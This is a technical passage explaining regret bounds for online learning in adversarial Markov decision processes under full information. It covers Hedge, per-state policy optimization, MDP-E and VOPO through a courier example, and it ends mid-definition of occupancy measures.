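# Learning in Markov decision processes with adversarially changing losses: regret bounds under full information

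## The learning problem: repeated episodes, changing losses and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the action incurs a loss, and chance selects the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Classical reinforcement learning assumes that both the losses and the transition probabilities stay fixed. In an *adversarial* MDP, the transition probabilities stay fixed but the losses may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, with no statistical assumptions about them. The "adversary" is whatever sets the losses, whether or not it is hostile.

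*Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) introduced the problem with the example of a long road trip, where the roads stay the same but their condition keeps changing, and the driver hears about the changes on the radio. The journal version, *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009), showed that several older problems have the same form. One is paging, where a computer's fast memory has room for only some of its pages. The state is the set of pages in memory. Swapping a page incurs a loss of 1, and a request incurs a loss of 1 if the page is missing and 0 if it is there. The requests are treated as adversarial because nobody can predict them. Another is inventory control, where a shop manager knows the distribution of demand but must decide how much to order while prices and storage costs change for outside reasons.

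The problem was new because it combined two subjects. Work on learning from "experts" already handled arbitrary losses, but actions in that setting don't affect the situation the learner faces next. Reinforcement learning handled such effects, but only when the loss function didn't change.

### States, policies and values

Suppose a courier leaves the same depot every morning for 10,000 days and chooses a road 10 times on the way to the last delivery. The district has 40 junctions, including the depot, and three roads leave each one. A closure may divert the courier from a road's usual destination to a neighbouring junction, with probabilities that never change. Each day the toll company sets the tolls on all 120 roads afresh, each between 0 and 1, and publishes the full list only in the evening.

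The courier faces $K = 10{,}000$ episodes of $H = 10$ steps each. The states are the $S = 40$ junctions, and the actions are the $A = 3$ roads out of each junction. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\ell_k(s,a) \in [0,1]$ is the loss for taking action $a$ in state $s$ in episode $k$. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, so it gives the courier a single road to take from each junction.

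The states are divided into $H$ layers, one per step. The first layer contains only the starting state $s_1$, and every transition leads from one layer to the next. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) remark in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* that the theory does not need this assumption, which only simplifies some arguments. Any process with $H$ steps satisfies it once each state has a separate copy for each step. Here $S$ is the total number of states over all steps, so if a paper counts $S$ states per step, its $S$ becomes $S/H$ when its bounds are compared with those here.

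The *value* $V_k^\pi(s)$ is the expected loss from state $s$ to the end of episode $k$ under policy $\pi$. The *action-value* $Q_k^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. Each determines the other:

$$Q_k^\pi(s,a) = \ell_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k^\pi(s'), \qquad V_k^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_k^\pi(s,a).$$

The value after the last step is zero, so one can fill in both tables backwards from the last layer. The notation $V_k^\pi$, without a state, means the value at $s_1$, which is the expected loss of the whole episode and lies between 0 and $H$.

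Episode $k$ then runs as follows.

1. The adversary picks the loss function $\ell_k$ and keeps it hidden.
2. The agent picks a policy $\pi_k$, using only what earlier episodes have shown.
3. Starting from $s_1$, the agent draws an action from $\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)$ in each state $s$ it reaches, and the environment draws the next state from $P$, until $H$ steps have passed.
4. The agent incurs the losses along its path, and the adversary reveals $\ell_k$.

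Restarting the process in every episode simplifies the problem. In the founding papers, the process never restarts, so the agent's current position depends on all its earlier policies. The bounds of Even-Dar and colleagues therefore involve a "mixing time", roughly how long a policy continues to affect the agent's position after the agent stops using it. With episodes, yesterday's route doesn't affect where the courier starts today.

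### Regret

The agent's aim is a small *regret*, which is its total expected loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi_k} - \min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^K V_k^{\pi}.$$

The minimum is easy to compute. Because $P$ never changes, a policy's total loss over all episodes equals its value in a single ordinary MDP with loss function $\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_K$. Working backwards through the layers and choosing the action with the lowest expected remaining loss in each state solves this MDP. The solution is a deterministic policy, so allowing randomized policies does not change the minimum. Allowing policies that depend on the path through the episode does not change it either. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that such policies matter only when the transitions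 are adversarial too.

Regret measures the learner's loss relative to that of the best fixed policy. If the toll company charges 1 on every road every day, the courier loses 100,000 over the whole period but has zero regret, because every other policy would have lost as much. No algorithm can guarantee a low total loss against such losses, which is why Even-Dar and colleagues aim only to compete with the best fixed policy. A guarantee of small regret is useful only to the extent that some fixed policy does well.

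Small regret can also mislead because regret compares the agent only with fixed policies. Suppose that at every junction one road has loss 0 on odd days and 1 on even days, a second road does the reverse, and the third always has loss 1. Any fixed policy has a total loss of at least 50,000 or so, while a courier who noticed the pattern would have a total loss of 0. An agent whose total loss is 50,000 has no regret here, even though it missed this obvious pattern. *Dynamic regret*, a stricter measure, lets the comparator change from episode to episode.

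Some papers, including the two by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, use rewards instead of losses. Setting $r = 1 - \ell$ converts one into the other. Since every episode has exactly $H$ steps, a policy's expected reward is $H$ minus its expected loss, so any two policies differ by the same amount in expected reward as in expected loss.

### What the adversary knows and what the agent sees

Three further choices pin the problem down.

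An *oblivious* adversary fixes the sequence $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ before the first episode, while an *adaptive* adversary may choose each loss function after seeing the earlier episodes. For example, a toll company is oblivious if it sets all its prices years ahead, and adaptive if it raises prices wherever the courier has recently been driving. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) observe in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret has a simple meaning when the adversary is oblivious, because the comparator would have incurred the loss that the formula assigns to it. Against an adaptive adversary, the tolls would have been different had the courier driven differently, and *policy regret* accounts for this.

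Under *full information*, the agent sees the entire loss function $\ell_k$ after episode $k$, including the losses of state-action pairs it did not visit. Under *bandit feedback*, it sees only the losses along its own path. In the courier example, the evening list gives the courier all 120 tolls each day, whereas receipts would give only the 10 on the route taken.

The **dynamics** are *known* if the agent has the transition probabilities from the start and *unknown* if it must estimate them from its own episodes. With known dynamics and full information, the courier can work out every evening the expected loss that any policy would have had that day, even if it has never tried that policy. Rosenberg and Mansour note that in this case the agent need not observe its own path, and the problem reduces to online learning with policies as the options.

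### Hedge

That reduction calls for a method of choosing among a finite number of options with changing losses. The standard one is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s. There are $N$ options and $K$ rounds, and option $i$ has loss $x_k(i) \in [0, M]$ in round $k$. Let $L_{k}(i)$ be the total loss of option $i$ over the first $k$ rounds. In round $k$, Hedge picks option $i$ with probability

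$$p_k(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{k-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\eta L_{k-1}(j)}},$$

where $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate. All options start level. An option that falls behind loses weight exponentially fast but never drops out altogether, and it can recover if its later losses are low.

The learner must randomize because an adversary that knows a deterministic rule can predict its next choice, then assign a loss of 1 to that option and 0 to all the others. Over $K$ rounds the rule loses $K$, while at least one of the $N$ options loses no more than $K/N$. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, stresses that even an oblivious adversary can do this, because it can simulate the rule before the game begins.

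With a suitable learning rate, the expected loss of Hedge exceeds that of the best single option by at most

$$M \sqrt{\frac{K \ln N}{2}}.$$

The proof follows the total weight $W_k = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_k(i)}$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. In each round

$$\frac{W_k}{W_{k-1}} = \sum_i p_k(i)\, e^{-\eta x_k(i)} \le \exp\!\Big(-\eta \sum_i p_k(i)\, x_k(i) + \frac{\eta^2 M^2}{8}\Big).$$

The equality follows from the definition of $p_k$. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average of an exponential when the variable lies in an interval of length $M$. The sum inside the exponential is Hedge's own expected loss in round $k$, so multiplying over all rounds gives an upper bound on $W_K$ in terms of Hedge's total expected loss:

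$$\ln W_K \le \ln N - \eta \cdot (\text{expected loss of Hedge}) + \frac{\eta^2 K M^2}{8}.$$

On the other side, $W_K$ is at least as large as the weight of the best option alone, so $\ln W_K \ge -\eta \min_i L_K(i)$. Put the two together and divide by $\eta$:

$$(\text{expected loss of Hedge}) - \min_i L_K(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K M^2}{8}.$$

Raising the learning rate shrinks the first term, which comes from not knowing at the start which of the $N$ options is good, but increases the second, which comes from overreacting to single rounds. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / K}\,/M$ makes the two terms equal and gives the bound. This choice requires knowing $K$ in advance. An agent that does not know $K$ can guess it, then double the guess and restart each time the guessed number of rounds runs out, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

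Nothing in the argument depends on where the losses came from. It holds for each sequence of losses separately, however strange.

For $N$ unrelated options, the bound is also close to the best possible. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each option loses 0 or 1 in each round. Every algorithm then loses $K/2$ on average, but the best of the $N$ options loses less, by about $\sqrt{(K \ln N)/2}$ when $K$ and $N$ are large. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents this example and calls such a close match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare.

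### Every policy as an option

The courier can now apply Hedge directly, with each deterministic policy as one option. Three choices at each of 40 junctions make $3^{40}$ policies, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Each evening the courier computes the expected toll $V_k^\pi$ of every policy from the published list, updates the weights, and draws one policy for the next morning. A day's loss lies between 0 and 10, so $M = 10$, and $\ln N = 40 \ln 3 \approx 43.9$. The regret is at most

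$$10 \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 43.9}{2}} \approx 4{,}690,$$

against a maximum possible loss of 100,000. That is less than half a toll unit per day more than the best of all the policies, whatever the toll company does with its price lists.

The enormous number of policies has little effect on the bound because it enters only through its logarithm. For about the first 22 days, the bound is larger than the most the courier could lose, so it guarantees nothing. After that, the bound on the average excess per day falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days.

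Full information is what makes this work. Hedge has a well-known adaptation to bandit feedback, Exp3, which estimates the losses it cannot see. In Seldin's analysis its bound carries an additional factor of $\sqrt{N}$, here about 3.5 billion, which makes it useless if each policy counts as a separate option. (Better bandit methods exist for MDPs. They exploit the fact that a toll on one road tells the agent something about every policy that uses the road.)

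For a general MDP, the same calculation bounds the regret by $H\sqrt{K S \ln A / 2}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors with the rate $\sqrt{H^3 S K \log A}$, where $S$ is the number of states per step. The two rates agree once $S$ is counted the same way in both.

Hedge is statistically sound here but takes too much computation, because it has to update one weight per policy. At a billion updates a second, the courier's computer would need about 385 years to get through a single evening. Ten more junctions would multiply that by 59,049. Even-Dar and colleagues dismissed the approach as computationally infeasible in their 2004 paper for this reason.

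Much of this comes from the random diversions. If every road always led to the same place, the courier would only have to choose a sequence of 10 roads. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such sequences, few enough for a laptop to handle, and the regret bound would drop to about 2,340. Even far larger maps would be manageable. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (Fan, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) shows that Hedge over all paths through a network without loops can be implemented efficiently. A path's loss is a sum over its roads, so its exponential weight is a product with one factor per road, and an algorithm can keep track of the factors instead of the paths. With random diversions, a policy's weight no longer splits into one factor per road, because how much the toll at a late junction matters depends on how likely the courier is to get there, which depends on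 the choices at all the earlier junctions.

Hedge over policies also wastes some information. It treats the $3^{40}$ policies as if their losses had nothing to do with one another, when in fact 120 published numbers determine all of them. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, work out how much regret is truly unavoidable with known dynamics and full information. Their lower bound is of order

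$$H \sqrt{K \min\{H \log A,\ \log(AS/H)\}},$$

and two algorithms, theirs and an older one, between them attain it up to constant factors. The number of states appears inside a logarithm here, whereas Hedge over policies has a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. For the courier, $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ takes the place of 43.9 under the square root. Constants aside, that is about a quarter of the regret.

There is good reason, then, to look for a faster and better algorithm. Keeping a separate weight for every policy is intractable, but the problem itself is not, since finding the best fixed policy in hindsight takes only one backward pass through a table of 120 summed tolls. Running a separate copy of Hedge at each junction to choose among its three roads would need 120 weights in all. However, a road's toll is a poor measure of how good the road is, because a road with a low toll can lead to a part of town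 where tolls are high.

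## Learning separately at every state

The remedy is to give the copy of Hedge at junction $s$ the action-value $Q_k^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ as the loss of road $a$, because this value also counts the tolls still to come. Even-Dar and colleagues used this idea to build the first efficient algorithm for adversarial MDPs.

An exact identity connects the local regrets to the total regret. Without it, it would not be obvious that this approach should work, because each copy keeps only its own regret small, while the courier cares about the whole day. The losses that one copy receives also depend on what the copies further along the route are doing.

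### The value-difference identity

Let $q^\pi(s)$ be the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ during an episode. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi^*$,

$$V_k^{\pi} - V_k^{\pi^*} = \sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s) \sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_k^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The left side is the gap between two policies over a whole episode. The inner sum on the right is a local gap, which measures how much worse it is, in state $s$, to draw one action from $\pi$ than from $\pi^*$ if the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards either way. The outer sum weights each local gap by the visits of $\pi^*$ to that state, and the action-values are those of $\pi$.

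The derivation uses hybrid plans. Plan $h$ follows $\pi^*$ for the first $h$ steps and $\pi$ for the rest, so plan 0 is $\pi$ and plan $H$ is $\pi^*$. Plans $h-1$ and $h$ differ only at step $h$. Both reach a state $s$ in layer $h$ with probability $q^{\pi^*}(s)$. Plan $h-1$ then draws its action from $\pi$ and plan $h$ from $\pi^*$, and both continue with $\pi$. The expected loss of plan $h-1$ minus that of plan $h$ is therefore the layer-$h$ part of the right-hand sum. Adding these differences for $h = 1, \dots, H$ cancels the expected losses of the intermediate plans and leaves $V_k^\pi - V_k^{\pi^*}$.

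A two-step day illustrates the identity. From the depot, the courier can take a left road with toll 0.2 or a right road with toll 0.5. The current policy goes left, where every onward road has toll 0.9, for a total of 1.1. At the right-hand junction it would choose a road with toll 0.6, although another road there has toll 0.1. The best policy goes right and then takes the road with toll 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The local gap at the depot is zero because, under the current policy, going left has action-value $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$ and going right has action-value $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. The whole difference of 0.5 between the two totals comes from the right-hand junction, which the current policy never reaches.

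If these tolls stay the same, the copy of Hedge at the right-hand junction gradually moves to the cheap road. The action-value of going right then falls towards 0.6, which gives the copy at the depot its first reason to switch. With full information and known dynamics, the learner can update both copies without visiting the junction.

### One copy of Hedge per state

Let $\pi^*$ now be the best fixed policy in hindsight. Neither $\pi^*$ nor the transition probabilities change between episodes, so the weights $q^{\pi^*}(s)$ do not change either, and one can sum over episodes inside them:

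$$R_K = \sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s) \left[\, \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_a \big(\pi_k(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_k^{\pi_k}(s,a) \right].$$

The bracket is the ordinary regret of the copy at $s$ against the comparator's choice there. Hedge's bound holds for every sequence of losses, including one that the other copies help to produce. Action-values lie between 0 and $H$, so each bracket is at most $H\sqrt{K \ln A / 2}$. The comparator visits one state per layer, so the weights add up to $H$, and

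$$R_K \le H^2 \sqrt{\frac{K \ln A}{2}}.$$

Each evening the courier makes one backward pass through the map to compute $Q_k^{\pi_k}$, then updates every junction by the rule

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{-\eta Q_k^{\pi_k}(s,a)}.$$

Methods that evaluate the current policy and then make a small change at every state are called *policy optimization* methods. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that TRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, belong to this family.

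For the courier, the bound is about 7,410, which is worse than the 4,690 for Hedge over policies. It can be tightened because only $H - h + 1$ steps remain in layer $h$, so the action-values there span at most $H - h + 1$. A copy that uses this smaller range has proportionally smaller regret. The ranges then sum to 55 instead of 100, and the bound falls to about 4,080. More importantly, the bound does not depend on the number of states. It would be the same for a city with a million junctions and the same ten steps per day, whereas the bound for Hedge over policies grows with $\sqrt{S}$.

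### MDP-E, for a process that never restarts

*The Online Loop-Free Stochastic Shortest-Path Problem* (Neu, György and Szepesvári, 2010) studies the layered, episodic form of the problem. The original algorithm, MDP-E ("MDP experts"), handles the harder case of a single run of $T$ steps without restarts, in which the losses can change at every step.

Without episodes there is no "rest of the day" over which to add up losses. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore assume that the process forgets. Write $dP^\pi$ for the distribution of the agent's position one step after it had distribution $d$, if it follows $\pi$. The *mixing time* is a number $\tau \ge 1$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ and all distributions $d$ and $d'$,

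$$\lVert dP^\pi - d'P^\pi \rVert_1 \le e^{-1/\tau}\, \lVert d - d' \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over all states. Two couriers who start in different places but follow the same policy thus become harder to tell apart with every step. Each policy $\pi$ then has a unique long-run distribution $d_\pi$ and a long-run average loss for each loss function. The action-value becomes the total expected excess over that average after a given first action. Since the influence of the start fades like $e^{-t/\tau}$, this total is finite, and Even-Dar and colleagues bound it by $3\tau$.

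The assumption is demanding because the inequality must hold after a single step and for every policy. A map without diversions violates it, because if a policy sends couriers from two junctions to two different junctions, they are exactly as far apart after the step as before. The assumption holds if, for example, every road has a one-in-four chance of ending at a uniformly random junction, which gives $\tau \approx 3.5$. For processes that mix very slowly, the paper suggests competing only with policies that mix within a chosen time.

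MDP-E then runs a separate copy of an experts algorithm, such as Hedge, in each state and feeds it the action-values of the current policy. A version of the value-difference identity also holds here, weighted by the comparator's long-run distribution $d_{\pi^*}$. If the agent incurred the long-run average loss of its current policy at every step, the proof would end as it did for episodes.

In reality, the agent's position takes time to adjust when its policy changes. A courier who reverses direction every hour never settles into the long-run pattern of either plan, so the long-run averages are a poor estimate of the tolls the courier pays. MDP-E therefore needs experts algorithms that change their action probabilities slowly. Even-Dar and colleagues require the absolute changes in each state's action probabilities to sum to at most $\sqrt{\ln A / t}$ at step $t$, and Hedge satisfies this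 with a suitable learning rate.

Suppose the policy changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The policy used $j$ steps ago then differed from the present one by at most $j\varepsilon$, and about a fraction $e^{-j/\tau}$ of the resulting displacement remains. Summing $j\varepsilon e^{-j/\tau}$ over all $j$ gives a lag of roughly $\tau^2 \varepsilon$. The mixing time is squared because about $\tau$ recent steps still matter, and the policy may have changed by $\tau\varepsilon$ over that period.

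The 2009 theorem gives the regret per step. Multiplied by $T$, it bounds the total regret by

$$4\tau^2 \sqrt{T \ln A} + \sqrt{3\tau\, T \ln A} + 4\tau .$$

The leading term comes from the lag, and Rosenberg and Mansour quote the bound as order $\tau^2\sqrt{T \ln A}$. The middle term seems to contain a slip. It relies on an experts algorithm with regret $\sqrt{TM \ln A}$ for losses between 0 and $M$, but multiplying all losses by $M$ must multiply the worst-case regret by $M$, not by $\sqrt{M}$. The 2004 version by Even-Dar and colleagues has the correct scaling, which changes the middle term to $3\tau\sqrt{T \ln A}$ and leaves the order of the bound unchanged. With $\tau \approx 3.5$, three roads per junction and 100,000 steps, the corrected bound is about 19,500.

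The bound can have a lower power of $\tau$ if it also depends on the number of states. *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) proves that, under the same mixing condition, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is at most $4\tau\sqrt{TS \ln A}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$. Even-Dar and colleagues also considered an alternative to MDP-E that adds random noise to the summed losses and solves the resulting MDP again at each step. It is efficient, but it can switch abruptly to a very different policy, and they analysed it only for the idealized case without lag.

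With restarts there is no lag, and the horizon $H$ plays the role of $\tau$. The regret is then of order $H^2\sqrt{K \ln A}$, which was the best published full-information rate for policy optimization with known dynamics until late 2026.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Hedge's bound includes a term for overreacting to single rounds, often called the *stability* term. In the argument above, every copy contributes a stability term of $\eta H^2/8$ per episode, because the analysis allows the choice of road to change the loss over the rest of the day by as much as $H$. The comparator passes $H$ junctions, so the total over $K$ episodes is $\eta H^3 K/8$. But the loss of an entire episode is at most $H$, so it cannot contain $H$ separate changes of size $H$. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, trace the excess to counting the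 same loss repeatedly. A high-loss district at the end of the route enters the action-values at every junction before it, and the analysis counts it each time.

The same weakness affected policy optimization under other kinds of feedback. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, February 2026) gave bounds for policy optimization under bandit feedback that were a factor of $H$ larger than those for methods that optimize over all states jointly. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, June 2026) matched the bounds of the joint methods under full information with unknown dynamics, but in that setting estimating the transitions adds regret of at least order $H^2\sqrt{K}$ whichever method is used.

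VOPO (Variance Optimistic Policy Optimization), which Schlisselberg and colleagues published in November 2026, removes a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ with known dynamics. It starts from a sharper bound for Hedge. If the losses $u_k(a)$ of the different options span at most $1/\eta$ in each round, the regret of Hedge is at most

$$\frac{\ln A}{\eta} + \eta \sum_{k=1}^K \operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_k}\big(u_k(a)\big).$$

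The proof tracks the total weight as before but replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality $e^y \le 1 + y + y^2$, which holds for $y$ between $-1$ and 1. Here $y$ is $-\eta$ times the difference between an option's loss and the average loss under Hedge's current probabilities. The average of $y$ is zero and the average of $y^2$ is $\eta^2$ times the variance of the loss, so the variance replaces the squared range. The variance is small when the copy of Hedge puts nearly all its probability on one action, or when the actions it still mixes have similar losses.

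The sum of these variances over a whole episode is limited. Suppose the courier follows a policy $\pi$ and keeps a running forecast of the day's total toll. The forecast changes when the courier draws a road, because $V^\pi(s)$ gives way to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and it changes again when chance decides where the road leads. Each change has average zero given everything before it, so the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the total:

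$$\sum_s q^\pi(s) \operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big(Q^\pi(s,a)\big) + \sum_{s,a} q^\pi(s,a) \operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\big(V^\pi(s')\big) = \operatorname{Var}(\text{total loss}).$$

This is the *law of total variance*. A total between 0 and $H$ has variance at most $H^2/4$, so the action variances over the whole episode sum to order $H^2$ rather than $H^3$.

The law of total variance does not apply directly to the regret bound, because it uses visits $q^\pi$ and action-values that belong to the same policy. In the regret bound, the variances come from the learner's policy $\pi_k$, but the value-difference identity weights them by the visits of the comparator $\pi^*$.

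This mismatch can lose the whole factor of $H$. Suppose a toll-free main road runs through the first $H/2$ junctions, and the current policy turns off it with probability $1/2$ at each one. The turnings lead alternately to streets that are free for the rest of the day and to streets with tolls totalling $H/2$. With suitable tolls at the far end of the main road, the expected remaining losses of turning off and staying on differ by $H/3$ at every junction, so the variance at each is $H^2/36$. The learner rarely gets past the first few junctions, so the variances weighted by its visit probabilities sum to less than $H^2/18$. The sum is $H^3/72$ when the weights come from a comparator that stays on the main road, because it passes all $H/2$ junctions.

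### The bonus in VOPO

VOPO resolves the mismatch with a fictitious discount on the tolls, the *stability-matching bonus*. (Schlisselberg and colleagues work with rewards and add the bonus; with losses one subtracts it.) At every state, the discount equals the stability term that Hedge is about to incur there:

$$b_k(s) = \eta \operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_k}\big(U_k(s,a)\big), \qquad U_k(s,a) = Q_k^{\pi_k}(s,a) - B_k(s,a).$$

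Here $B_k(s,a)$ is the expected sum of the discounts from state $s$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi_k$. Each copy of Hedge receives the discounted action-values $U_k(s,\cdot)$ instead of $Q_k^{\pi_k}(s,\cdot)$.

The definition is not circular, even though $B_k(s,a)$ includes $b_k(s)$, because $b_k(s)$ is the same for every action in state $s$ and adding a constant does not change a variance. Only the discounts in later layers matter, and a backward pass computes them first. Luo, Wei and Lee used a related bonus in 2021, but they analyzed it using the average square of the action-values instead of the variance. A constant shift changes an average square, so they had to inflate the bonus to compensate.

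Write $B_k^\pi$ for the expected total discount that policy $\pi$ collects in episode $k$. Applying the value-difference identity and the variance bound to the discounted losses gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \Big[\big(V_k^{\pi_k} - B_k^{\pi_k}\big) - \big(V_k^{\pi^*} - B_k^{\pi^*}\big)\Big] \le \frac{H \ln A}{\eta} + \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_s q^{\pi^*}(s)\, b_k(s).$$

The last double sum is the troublesome stability term with the comparator's visits as weights. By the choice of $b_k$, it is also exactly the total discount that the comparator would collect, $\sum_k B_k^{\pi^*}$. The same quantity stands on the left, so it cancels:

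$$R_K \le \frac{H \ln A}{\eta} + \sum_{k=1}^K B_k^{\pi_k}.$$

Only the learner's own discounts remain, and they weight the learner's variances by its own visits, as in the law of total variance. In the main-road example, a comparator that stays on the road to the end receives a discount at every junction, and these discounts offset the large stability term that its visits create.

Two gaps in the argument remain. Hedge's variance bound needs discounted action-values that span at most $1/\eta$, and a moderate discount at each of $H$ steps could add up to far more. Schlisselberg and colleagues rule this out by induction from the last layer, with a learning rate of at most $1/(12H)$. They measure performance by the reward $1 - \ell_k$ and suppose that the reward and discounts from any later layer onward total at most $1/(4\eta)$. A second variance inequality then bounds the accumulated variance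 by twice this maximum times the expected total of reward and discounts. Multiplying by $\eta$ shows that the expected discounts from any state are at most half of that expected total. They are therefore no larger than the expected reward alone, which is at most the number of steps left.

The other gap is that the discounts depend on the variance of $U_k$, which itself contains discounts, while the law of total variance covers only $Q_k^{\pi_k}$. The variance of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two variances. The part from $Q_k^{\pi_k}$ contributes at most $2\eta H^2$ per episode, and the second inequality bounds the part from later discounts by $\tfrac{2}{3} B_k^{\pi_k}$. Moving this to the left side gives $B_k^{\pi_k} \le 6\eta H^2$, and so

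$$R_K \le \frac{H \ln A}{\eta} + 6\eta H^2 K .$$

With $1/\eta = \sqrt{HK/\ln A} + 12H$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3 K \log A}$.

With the constants in the proof, VOPO's bound for the courier's ten-step days is about 18,900, while the bound for running plain Hedge at every junction is 4,080. VOPO's bound becomes smaller only when an episode has several hundred steps.

### A route without an explicit bonus

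A month earlier, Li and Tsuchiya had found a different way to avoid the repeated counting. Their algorithm replaces the ordinary average in the value of a state by a softened minimum:

$$\tilde V_k(s) = -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{-\eta \tilde Q_k(s,a)}, \qquad \tilde Q_k(s,a) = \ell_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde V_k(s').$$

Each copy of Hedge then uses $\tilde Q_k$ as its loss. The softened value never exceeds the ordinary average of $\tilde Q_k$, and the gap between them grows as the actions differ more, so the softened value already discounts volatile states. Li and Tsuchiya show that the update is the same as one with an explicit bonus equal to this gap.

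Their proof never bounds the stability term state by state. Hedge's updates telescope to give

$$R_K \le \frac{H \ln A}{\eta} + \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_k^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_k(s_1)\big),$$

and the difference in the last sum depends only on the distribution of the learner's total loss $Z$ in the episode: it is at most $\mathbb{E}[Z] + \tfrac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta Z}]$. Li and Tsuchiya state their theorems for bandit feedback, where the algorithm must work with estimated losses that can be very large. The inequalities also hold for the true losses, however. Under full information $Z$ lies between 0 and $H$, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the difference by $\eta H^2/8$. The best learning rate then gives

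$$R_K \le \sqrt{\frac{H^3 K \ln A}{2}},$$

the same rate as VOPO with a much smaller constant. For the courier it comes to about 2,340.

Hedge over the 59,049 road sequences on a map without diversions has the same figure, because the softened update on such a map is equivalent to Hedge over routes. It multiplies the probability of each route by the exponential of $-\eta$ times the route's toll and then rescales. With diversions, Hedge over policies no longer splits into one factor per road, but the same local rule keeps the guarantee. VOPO's explicit bonus is used for a separate purpose, when Schlisselberg and colleagues run the algorithm on estimated transition probabilities.

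### Why one learning rate appears to be stuck

The rate $\sqrt{H^3 K \log A}$ matches the known-dynamics lower bound only when the number of states is exponential in $H$. For the courier, that means nearly 200,000 junctions. On smaller maps, O-REPS, a 2013 algorithm that optimizes over all states jointly, achieves $H\sqrt{K}$ up to logarithmic factors. Schlisselberg and colleagues give an example that suggests why policy optimization has not matched this rate.

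In the first half of the episode, the agent faces $H/2$ separate experts problems, one per step, in which its choice affects only the loss of that step. The second half is a single experts problem with losses of order $H$, because one choice determines the losses of all the remaining steps. Suppose that every choice is between two roads, and that in the first half one road always has loss 0 and the other always has loss 1. A copy of Hedge with learning rate $\eta$ loses about $0.7/\eta$ before it settles on the road with loss 0, so the total loss in the first half is about $0.35H/\eta$. In the second half, suppose that one road has loss $H/2$ and the other has loss 0, and that they swap losses after every episode. Whenever Hedge favours one road, it is the road that had loss 0 in the previous episode and now has loss $H/2$. For small $\eta$, this adds about $\eta H^2 K/32$ to the regret over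 all episodes.

The small problems call for a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the large one for a rate of order $1/(H\sqrt{K})$. If each had its own, both halves would have regret of order $H\sqrt{K}$. With a shared rate the sum

$$\frac{0.35\,H}{\eta} + \frac{\eta H^2 K}{32}$$

is at least about $0.2\sqrt{H^3 K}$, whatever the value of $\eta$. VOPO's bonus does not help, because no choice in this example affects which later discounts the agent can collect.

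In the example, setting the rates in advance by the number of steps left would assign them in the wrong order, because the early choices have the most steps left and would get the slowest rates, although their stakes are the smallest. Schlisselberg and colleagues conclude that policy optimization appears to need rates that adapt to the data, for instance a separate one for each state, but they have not proved that every method with a shared rate must fail. They see another difficulty in the lower bound, which suggests that an algorithm with regret of order $H\sqrt{K}$ must depend logarithmically on the number of states. It is unclear how updates that treat each state separately could produce such a dependence.

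## Learning over state-visit frequencies (occupancy measures)

O-REPS obtains a logarithmic dependence on the number of states by optimizing over all states together. It chooses how often the agent will visit each state and take each action there, rather than adjusting the action probabilities state by state. The visit probabilities, which were only weights in the value-difference identity, are now the decision variables.

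### From policies to visit frequencies

The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is the table

$$q^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

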